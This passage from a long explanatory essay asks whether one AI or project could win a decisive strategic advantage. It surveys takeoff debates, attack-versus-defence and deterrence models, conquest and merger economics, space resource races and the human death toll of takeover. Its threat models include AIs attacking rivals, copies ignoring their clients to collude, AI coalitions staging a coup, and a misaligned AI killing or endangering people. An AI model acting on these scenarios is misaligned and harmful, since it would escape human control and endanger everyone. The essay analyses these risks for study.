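Hanson doubts that any single project could build up a large lead over the others. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces his description of the scenario he objects to, a "local" explosion. In this scenario, a small team with one AI system and a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a big innovation in software architecture, and the team and its AI then improve very quickly. To take over the world this way, the team would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Everyone else is already trying hard to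 innovate, and Hanson doesn't see what would give one small group such an advantage.

Hanson's main reason is that he thinks intelligence just means being good at many mental tasks, and that a system gets good at many tasks by combining thousands of useful parts. If so, there is no single place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. He compares AI to industry, which took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places. Somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a lone blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it.

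Trade also keeps competitors close together. A team that improves its software usually sells access to it, and its customers build on the improvement. A team that keeps everything secret holds its rivals back a little but gives up the revenue that would have funded its next project. Hanson accepts that a firm can sometimes get a large lead in one product through a secret innovation. Nations grow much more steadily because they combine the work of many firms, and a nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. He thinks human-level AI would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than to a firm's, so its development should be steady too.

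Hanson makes one exception, for whole brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first one that works could bring a sudden gain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the dispute after an AI program did unexpectedly well at the board game Go, which Yudkowsky took as support for his side. Hanson replied that a Go program, like most software products, has a narrow range of abilities, and that big gains from small teams are unsurprising for such programs. He would be more impressed by data on many software projects showing that some AI innovations are both much larger and much more general than usual.

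Large language models do not fit part of this argument well. One training method can improve a model at translation, programming and mathematics all at once, which looks much more like a general innovation than thousands of separate ones. But several companies build such models with broadly similar methods, as we would expect on Hanson's view.

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the writer Vinding agrees with Hanson and argues that AI could improve very rapidly while the growth is spread across a whole economy of machines rather than concentrated in one AI. If the number of agents writing software suddenly rose a millionfold, chip production and energy supply would soon replace software as the main constraints. To get past those, the AI's owner would have to advance mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation, which nearly everyone in the world is already working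 on.

Vinding borrows an example from the technologist Ramez Naam. The chipmaker Intel uses computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. This feedback loop never let Intel pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, so a company can improve its own tools without explosive growth. The example is weaker evidence about a company whose tools could replace its engineers, because Intel always had to hire more people.

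In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky replies by asking why the country that knows the most hasn't pulled further and further ahead, as it should if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders, so countries that are behind can easily import it and catch up. When knowledge can't spread, the leader does pull away. Early humans left chimpanzees further and further behind because the genetic changes that improved human brains did not spread to chimpanzees. An AI that rewrites itself and keeps the results private might pull away from its competitors in the same way.

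Vinding rejects the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans acquired symbolic language, which let them accumulate science, while chimpanzees have neither. He regards this as a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat against an opponent who already has both. He is probably right that no future gap will be of quite that kind, but Yudkowsky's point about knowledge doesn't depend on such a gap. If two rivals start with the same science, one can still pull ahead by making most of the new discoveries and not sharing them.

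### Whether a soft takeoff could still produce a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that one project could win even in the soft takeoff Christiano described. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how large a lead a project would need to take over the world.

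Kokotajlo began with military history. He compared powers using the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. A single warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the type it replaced, and he thought a fighter plane would have much the same advantage over planes built 30 years earlier. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world during the industrial era. None had such a lead, because several powers advanced together and kept one another in check. If history now runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and about 4 months.

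In his simple model of how a project might get that far ahead, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret. The leader therefore has more ideas to work with than any single rival and discovers new ones slightly faster. Its lead over the second-best project grows, even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more ideas.

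Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep its secrets more easily than a national economy could, and would need to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb even though its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo also did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research had sped up.

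In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and its lead shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. If progress were only 10 to 100 times as fast as in that era, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range is less than the 30 years he thought necessary.

A bigger problem led Kokotajlo to withdraw a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from early 2021. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold for everyone, the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in about five weeks. The leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas to stay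 a year ahead.

He compares the two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second is still three seconds behind at the top. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

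Suppose growth speeds up tenfold, so that ability multiplies by 10 every 36 days instead of every year. By the gap formula, if the lag stays at four months, the gap grows from about 2 to more than 2,000. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 12 days, the gap stays at about 2. A faster takeoff therefore helps the leader a great deal if its progress comes from its own work, but hardly at all if it comes from discoveries everyone shares.

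Kokotajlo said that his original argument now led "to something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely a takeoff spreads across the world, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also expected a decisive advantage to be more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, partly because spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does.

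One commenter asked whether the ability to conquer the world should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The question is a good one, because an army with better weapons wins whether its opponent is five weeks or five years from inventing the same weapons, as long as the war ends before the opponent catches up. A shorter lag leaves less time to use an advantage, but the advantage itself may be as large as before.

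The two sides may also have been picturing different competitors. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo pictured a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism rather than war, quite possibly after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

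### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the whole question as a race between the first AI's attack and the second AI's defence. They assume that the first powerful AI wants to disable every potential rival permanently, and that any later AI tries to protect itself. Their model depends on three lengths of time:

- attack time (AT), which the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack;
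- defence time (DT), which the second AI needs to set up its defence;
- lag time (LT), by which the second AI starts its takeoff later than the first.

The takeoff itself lasts TT for both. It ends when an AI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. If the first AI's takeoff begins at time zero, its attack comes at TT + AT and its rival's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if

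TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT.

For example, if an attack takes six weeks, a defence takes two weeks and the lag is five weeks, the attack comes a week before the defence is ready. With a lag of three weeks, the defence is ready first and both AIs survive.

Takeoff time drops out of the formula, so on this model a hard takeoff is no more likely than a soft one to produce a single winner. That result is weaker than it looks, because the three remaining times probably depend on how fast AI is improving. If a rapid takeoff cuts attack time from months to days while the lag stays at four months, the first AI gains a lot from the speed. The result also depends on an assumption acknowledged in the paper, that every attack is certain to succeed or certain to fail. If the chance of success increases with the gap in ability, the shape of the takeoff matters again.

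To get probabilities, they rank the three times by length. The first AI always wins if the defence or the lag is longer than the attack. That covers four of the six possible orders. In the other two, where the attack takes longest, the result depends on the exact times. In one example, somebody who expects a lag of months, an attack of days and a defence half as long as the attack gives the four winning orders a total probability of 92 percent, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. In a second example, they draw the times from bell curves. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack of 6 and a defence of 3, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

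One tentative view, based mainly on research on computer security, is that the first AI has the advantage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a one in a hundred chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. Defence becomes effective once the defender can find nearly all the flaws, so large investments in security might reverse the advantage.

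An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if it thinks the chance of success is above one third. If retaliation would lower the value of failure to −200, it should attack only if it thinks the chance is above about 87 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an attack in most cases unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

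The second AI could in principle attack first, but it would have to catch up and complete its attack before the leader could set up a defence. If neither AI knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend, because an AI that prepares an attack and turns out to be second might be destroyed before it can act.

More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and those chances were independent, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of beating all ten. But the chances might not be independent. If all ten ran on the same operating system, one flaw could be enough to defeat them all.

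The model leaves out bargaining. The justification given is an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, that states fight wars that leave both sides worse off because they may lie about their strength and may be unable to commit to a deal. A leading AI could likewise accept concessions from its rival and then attack anyway. The argument seems plausible for two AIs that cannot inspect each other, but less so if they could verify each other's code or had much to gain from trade.

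### Nuclear-armed rivals

A defence that can't fully protect its owner can still deter an attacker by making victory too damaging. Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence was central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, because each expected the other to retaliate. If deterrence continues to work, even a very large lead in AI might not be decisive.

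*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the view that AI could overcome this obstacle the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, whoever first automates AI research keeps pulling further ahead, then uses the lead to develop new weapons. These might include huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, thinks that a lead of months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

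Such a leader would have to defeat its enemy's secure second strike. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani explains this as a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That ability depends more on how many weapons would survive the attack than on how many the state had before it.

Lalwani and her colleague Sam Winter-Levy doubt that AI would give anyone enough confidence to attack. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, considers a first strike that is 95 percent effective. The surviving 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage to the United States, and most leaders would not take that risk. A cyberattack on the chain of command might not help either, since some states have systems designed to retaliate even if their command networks are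 down. Like Tomasik, they point to American restraint when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, which they attribute to ethical and political constraints.

Others think AI could change this. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead might let one power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, thinks superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems.

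The disagreement is partly about takeoff speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept, in their interview with Rodriguez, that a very fast takeoff could leave rivals temporarily vulnerable before they had time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates this with a hypothetical from the Cold War. Suppose the United States had had fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The Americans would have been tempted to attack before Soviet forces became harder to destroy, and the Soviets would have been tempted to attack first. Technology actually advanced slowly enough for both sides to protect their weapons, but automated military research might move one side forward by decades before the other could respond.

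Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI guarantees victory. AI at level 30 might easily defeat AI at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over AI at level 29. The leader would then need a very large lead, and its rivals would have strong reasons to prevent one. They could steal the leading model, sabotage the project, or bomb the data centre where it runs. Some strategists hope the threat of such attacks would stop anyone from racing ahead, an arrangement known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to at most delay such a lead. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed large data centres to move beyond the current frontier. If security improved enough to make sabotage impossible, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

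They also note that a country that wins the race might not control the AI it has built. Very rapid development makes humans more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no country has a decisive advantage.

Most of these arguments assume the leader is a government that wants to protect its cities. A misaligned AI might not care about cities, but it would still care about power plants, chip factories and its own hardware, so the threat of retaliation could restrain it for a while. Once it had backup systems in places missiles could not reach, the threat would do little to deter it. The Cold War evidence is therefore more reassuring about states than about an AI acting for itself.

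### What counts as one AI

All of these arguments assume that we can count the competitors. AI systems are harder to count than countries, because a company that has trained one model can run many thousands of copies of it. If the copies of each model pursue the same goal and cooperate, they are effectively one very large competitor, so a world with three leading models and millions of running copies would have three competitors.

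Copies can also work against each other. Two firms might use the same model to negotiate a contract, with each copy trying to get a better price for its own client. Whether they are one AI or two depends on whether they would disregard their clients' instructions and work together if that better served some aim of their own.

Copies of an AI might also act together without being asked. Even if they managed this on a limited task, they would find it much harder to keep up a joint effort to gain power for months against humans and rival AIs.

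If copies of a model cooperate, stealing the leading model does less to prevent a single winner than it seems to. Suppose a country steals the model and runs it on its own chips. The gap in ability disappears, but if the model is misaligned, both countries now depend on copies that may share the same unintended goal. Those copies could already be in a position to win together as a single AI, even while power appears balanced between the two governments.

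Different models could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo came to worry less about one project overtaking the others and more about powerful AI systems banding together and staging something like a coup. Whether such a coalition would count as a single power depends on how firmly its members could bind themselves to a common plan.

### Stated probabilities of a single winner

Estimates of the chance of a single winner are hard to compare because they refer to different events. In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI or AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed a soft takeoff, 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. His estimate covered only whether a project would have this ability. If half of the projects that had it used it successfully, a 30 percent chance of having it would mean a 15 percent chance of an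 actual takeover. In his 2021 review, he withdrew much of the reasoning behind the estimate but did not give a new number.

Hanson says the chance of a local explosion is above zero, but the idea has received more attention than it deserves. Vinding calls widely distributed growth "considerably more likely" than concentrated growth. Neither rules out the possibility that growth could begin in many places and one power could still win later by conquest or merger.

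The 92 percent in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper is the highest of these figures, but it is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that at least one AI already exists that plans strategically and seeks power, that this AI attacks, that the lag is months, and that the attack takes only days. If the lag were days and the attack took months, a single winner would be very unlikely under the same model, as long as the defence was quick.

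## Whether many AIs would end as one power over the solar system

Several AIs could emerge from a takeoff about equally strong and still end up under a single power a century later. Tomasik expects this in the long run, either because one faction takes over or because the factions reach a stable agreement.

Part of his argument is that an AI would have less to fear from rebellion than a king does. A king needs soldiers and officials, who have their own interests and might turn against him. An AI that rules other machines can reprogram them to want to obey. The more authority it gains, the less it has to fear from inside, so only an outside power could remove it. Once it controls everything, no outside power is left, except perhaps aliens.

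If he is right, a many-AI world can turn into a singleton, but a singleton never breaks up. Suppose the chance of that change is 1 percent each year. A singleton is then more likely than not after 69 years and 99 percent likely after about 460. A smaller yearly chance would only delay the result, provided it stayed constant.

But singletons might break up. If they did so at a rate of 0.5 percent a year, the world would be divided about a third of the time in the long run. Takeovers might also become harder as rivals learn to defend themselves. If the 1 percent yearly chance of a takeover halved every decade, the chance that a singleton would ever form would be about 18 percent.

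History gives some support to both sides. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson points out that competition has reigned over four billion years of life on Earth. He argues from this that competition doesn't destroy everything of value, but it also counts against the idea that competition is inherently short-lived. But no ruler in that time could rewrite the minds of its subjects. Living things have also merged into larger units. *The Future of Darwinism*, another of Tomasik's essays, notes that the cells of an organism carry out instructions in their shared DNA, while states still have internal conflicts. He wonders whether this merging will continue until it produces a world government, and quotes Bostrom's view that a singleton is "more likely true than not".

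### Conquest

Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (2016), a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, starts from the question of why strong powers today don't take everything from weak ones. One reason is that conquest takes a lot of resources. Another is that a victim's most valuable possession is often its ability to work, and enslaving people destroys much of that value. AIs might face neither obstacle. A far stronger AI could win with few resources and then run copies of itself on the captured computers, which would be as productive as before.

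In Hoffman's model, an AI attacks when it expects to capture more than it could gain by spending the same effort on trade or self-improvement. Suppose an attack uses up effort worth 15 and has a 50 percent chance of capturing resources worth 40. The AI expects to capture 20, so the attack is worthwhile. If the victim can destroy half of those resources before it falls, the expected capture drops to 10 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The same is true if attacking would end future trade worth 8 to the attacker, because it would then give up 23 in effort and trade to capture an expected 20.

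Other AIs can also punish an attacker, which might make conquest unprofitable. But Hoffman notes that a weaker AI that specialised in fighting could defeat a richer one that neglected defence. Each AI therefore has a reason to arm, even though all of them would do better if they only traded.

People who expect one AI to win and people who expect many disagree partly about how size affects growth. Large human organisations become slow and wasteful because their members pursue their own interests. An AI made up of copies with the same goal might not have this problem, so a small early advantage could keep growing until nobody could resist that AI. But its rivals could see this coming and unite against it. If one power has 40 percent of all resources and two others have 30 percent each, the largest might defeat either of the others alone but not both together, so those two have a strong reason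 to join forces before it defeats one of them.

The number of AIs also changes how much depends on the first one. If the first AI takes control permanently, its developers have one chance to give it good goals, but if nobody can take control, developers can learn from its mistakes and build better AIs. Strong defences make it more likely that nobody can take control, but they would also prevent a well-intentioned AI from disarming a dangerous rival.

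Even when conquest looks like a bad investment, fear of it might lead to a race. If one AI project believes it can win everything, the others no longer expect peaceful trade, so they must choose between trying to win and probably ending up with nothing. Hoffman points out that this holds even if they think the first project is too optimistic. Secrecy increases the fear, because each project also has to worry about rivals it doesn't know of.

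### Mergers and binding agreements

Two AIs could avoid a war by merging. Suppose the stronger has 70 percent of all resources and the weaker has 30 percent, each one's chance of victory equals its share, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner. If they fought, the stronger could expect 56 percent of the original total and the weaker 24 percent. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the weaker between 24 and 44 percent.

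In Hoffman's version of such a deal, the stronger AI takes over but changes its own goals so that it spends part of the combined resources on the weaker one's goals. He puts that part between nothing and the weaker AI's original share. If the stronger AI were 95 percent sure to win, the weaker one could expect only 4 percent from a war and might accept very little. A merger also avoids the risk, common with treaties, that either side might later break its promise. But each AI has to verify the merged system's goals before it gives up control.

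A larger group of AIs could keep separate goals and agree on a common enforcer. Hoffman imagines that most AIs jointly design a system that could take over any of them but would only enforce their agreement. Forethought suggests "treaty bots", which would enforce a deal between two parties and could keep doing so even if both came to regret it. It also expects that major powers might accept stronger global government to manage very rapid technological change.

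It is unclear whether such a world has only one power. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Hoffman's post, would call it a "cooperative singleton" if the parties cooperated enough for the world to act consistently as one. Hoffman agreed that the line is blurry. An enforcer might prevent war but leave each AI free to use its own territory as it liked. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if different groups divided up the resources, the division could become permanent. In that case, many owners might survive under a single enforcer.

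Agreements of this kind are hard to reach while the balance of power is changing. An AI that has 30 percent of all resources today but expects 45 percent next year has little reason to accept a permanent share of 30 percent. The enforcer is also dangerous because it has to be strong enough to defeat any group of members that breaks the agreement. If its designers get its goals wrong, it becomes the dominant AI they were trying to prevent.

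Rivals might hold one another back without a treaty. In another of Hoffman's examples, a few large AIs rent out many weaker assistants to humans. Any large AI could become more efficient by putting all its resources into a single system that served only its own goals, but its rivals' assistants would detect and stop this. Such a world might stay divided for a long time, provided the surveillance kept working.

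### Outgrowing everyone else

Two powers that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same ratio. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large after a century. To become dominant by growth alone, the leader has to grow faster than everyone else.

Something like this happened in the Industrial Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* estimates that British income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is 25 times Mali's today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with that period and presents current policy as groundwork for American dominance in AI. But Britain never came close to controlling the world economy by itself, so AI would have to produce a much larger divergence.

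Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how it might. If machines can do all the work, a country can invest its output in building more workers, which produce still more output. Growth might then keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much, as the essay acknowledges. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/600. The larger one grows at 10 percent a year at first and the smaller one at 6.7 percent. After five years their outputs are 120 and 60, and after nine years they are 600 and 100. Shortly before the end of the tenth year, the larger country produces 98 percent of the total. As in the software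 growth model, the infinite output that follows is an artefact of the equation.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off and the rest of the world kept trading, the other three quarters would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks AI might raise the US share to about 70 percent, if it repeated Britain's eightfold gain during the Industrial Revolution. The gain has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter can't grow eightfold. If that ratio rose from one third to eight thirds, the United States would produce 73 percent of world output.

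No country makes everything it needs, either. The machines that produce advanced chips come from other countries, and rebuilding such industries at home would be slow and costly. A leading country might accept this, because if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, its share of world output would stay the same, and at very high growth rates its output would soon recover.

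The most serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought expects the same with AI. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build better robots, which would then be in German factories. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making extremely profitable sales. Forethought thinks a bloc of allies might do so by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or a small group might after seizing power.

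One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. With a long enough head start, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This seems plausible if AI ability keeps rising quickly. But if software improvement levels off after a few months, other countries could develop nearly equal AI while the leader was still building its factories.

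A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country, whose government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

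A company would have to grow even faster. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thinks a takeover by such a company is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". Forethought estimates that the doubling time soon after human-level AI would be about a year. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. A later note puts the chance of a takeover somewhat higher, since the company might already have far more capable AI by then.

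### The energy of the solar system

The Sun emits about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2×10¹³. The ratio is about 1.9×10¹³, or 44 doublings.

| Level of energy use | Watts | Doublings from today | At one doubling a year | At one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
| 0.1 percent of the Sun's output | 3.8×10²³ | 34 | 34 years | 2 years 10 months |
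| The Sun's entire output | 3.8×10²⁶ | 44 | 44 years | 3 years 8 months |

Most of this growth has to happen in space. Forethought notes that if fusion power on Earth reached half the energy of the sunlight that falls on the planet, Earth would warm by tens of degrees. Growth on Earth would reach that level after about 12 doublings, which leaves 32 for the rest of the solar system.

Nobody knows how fast industry in space could double. Forethought thinks production run by AI and robots might double every few years or months, judging by how quickly existing factories can make more factories and robots. The growth of bacteria and other living things suggests that doubling in days or weeks might eventually be possible. But living things stop growing when they run short of a nutrient, and space industry might similarly run short of some rare material.

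However many doublings it takes to use all of the Sun's output, two powers that start equal and both double every year would each end with half of it. But a small difference in growth rate can give one power a large lead. If one doubles every 11 months and the other every 12, the faster one completes 44 doublings in just over 40 years and is then nearly 13 times as large. With equal growth rates, a power that starts ahead can become dominant only by force or by claiming scarce places before anyone else.

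### Claims to resources in space

Claiming space resources first could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. Other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the leader had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy and materials, catching up wouldn't help them much. Forethought isn't sure whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 60 percent of space. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, but being first might bring a large advantage. In an earlier paper, Forethought compares this with the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia is still powerful today, despite several political upheavals, largely because of that land.

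The post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun. Miners would turn asteroid material into panels, which would power more mining. In the 2013 plan that the post starts from, collecting the material takes 31 years, and 99 percent of it is collected in the last four. The post estimates, as a subjective opinion, that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years.

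In one of the post's examples, a company invests $500 million and a rival notices four years later. By then the company's panels have multiplied about 80-fold, so the rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. If the rival invests only $500 million and both then grow at the same rate, the first company stays 80 times as large and has nearly 99 percent of the energy when no unclaimed sunlight is left.

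The first company could also put its panels closer to the Sun and shade its rival's. The rival might then move its panels closer still, and this could continue until the panels overheated or melted. The company with the most heat-resistant panels would probably win, which makes lasting shared control less likely.

A secret project would have the best chance of a long head start. The post's author sees only about a 20 percent chance that somebody could disguise a swarm as ordinary asteroid mining, and even then not for long. One commenter likens building a self-replicating factory in space with today's technology to a medieval blacksmith building a modern battery plant. Developing the necessary technology would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. Another commenter doubts that any power with that technology would wait a year before using it. If so, head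 starts would be short, but at one doubling a month, a three-month lead would still mean an eightfold advantage.

The law does little to prevent such a race. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, allow companies to mine asteroids. According to the post, it is currently legal to gain control of the Sun's energy by building a swarm. Clearer rules might help even without a world police force. Forethought expects other countries to be more willing to intervene early if a power grab plainly breaks the law.

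Countries are already competing for good locations on the Moon, though on a much smaller scale. The Belfer Center's *New space race* describes rivalry between the United States and China over the Moon's south pole, which probably has a lot of water ice. The first to arrive could influence who else gets access. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Powering the Next Space Age*, NASA aims to build a nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030, while China and Russia plan one for the mid-2030s.

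### Distance, defence and diverging copies

No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 8 minutes from the Sun to Earth and about 4 hours to Neptune. For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a message to Neptune would seem to take more than five months. A ruler near the Sun would therefore have to let machines near Neptune make most decisions themselves.

That doesn't rule out a singleton. Britain governed much of India when letters took months, although its officials there often did as they pleased. Sunlight is also easiest to collect near the Sun. Light crosses Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, while a panel at Neptune receives about one nine-hundredth as much sunlight as the same panel near Earth. A power that controlled the inner solar system could leave the outer planets alone and still have nearly all the energy, unless fusion fuel from the giant planets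 became more important than sunlight.

Distance might help defenders by giving them time to prepare. Forethought thinks whole star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. Within one solar system that advantage is much smaller, because an attacker can reach its target in months or years and a laser beam arrives in minutes or hours. Panels in open space are also thin and hard to protect. But the attacker's panels are vulnerable too, so rivals might deter each other as nuclear powers do.

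Isolated copies of an AI might stop being reliable servants. They would learn from different experiences and repair themselves in different ways, and some might develop goals of their own. The ruler could keep resetting them to an approved version, but that would erase what they had learned about local conditions. Tomasik's stability argument depends on servants that never develop other goals, yet he says in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that keeping goals fixed seems very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones. If some servants do develop other goals, the ruler can still win by controlling their energy supply, but it then faces the same danger of rebellion as a human king.

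## What one dominant AI would do with living humans

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives three reasons people might die if one misaligned AI took control of the solar system. Killing them might help the AI take or keep power, its factories might make Earth unlivable, or it might want people dead or changed so much that they would regard the change as dying. A weak wish to keep people alive could prevent some of these deaths but not others. An AI that cares slightly about humans might build more slowly for their sake, but it probably wouldn't accept a lower chance of winning a war.

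The death toll of the takeover itself depends largely on how strong the AI is at the time. A weak AI might carry out threats to make governments back down, or start a pandemic because it has no surer way to win. A much stronger AI could take power with hardly any violence and might want human allies for a while, for example to run power plants and chip factories. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Failed attempts by earlier AIs would add to the death toll.

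An AI need not be hostile to humans for its industry to kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects such an AI to burn the biosphere for fuel because, as he recalls, a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, Earth would freeze. The AI would also have reason to see humans as a danger, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

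The fuel argument is the weakest of these. Even if every square metre of the planet held as much energy as Soares recalls, burning all of it would yield less energy than the Sun puts out in a thousandth of a second. One commenter responds to the point about danger by suggesting that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each human, using little energy compared with the human's own body. Damage to the climate is harder to dismiss, because continued industrial growth on Earth would overheat the planet. In a reply to Soares, Christiano considers this a much more plausible cause of death than a shell around the Sun.

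### What it would cost to spare people

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that doesn't care about humans won't leave a gap in its solar panels to let sunlight reach Earth, even though Earth intercepts only about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's money is about $77, and he won't give a stranger that much merely because he would hardly notice the loss.

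Christiano agrees that sparing humans would take very few resources but draws a different conclusion. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, being kind to strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with even one such side interest in humans should be willing to give up that small a share of its resources to keep them alive.

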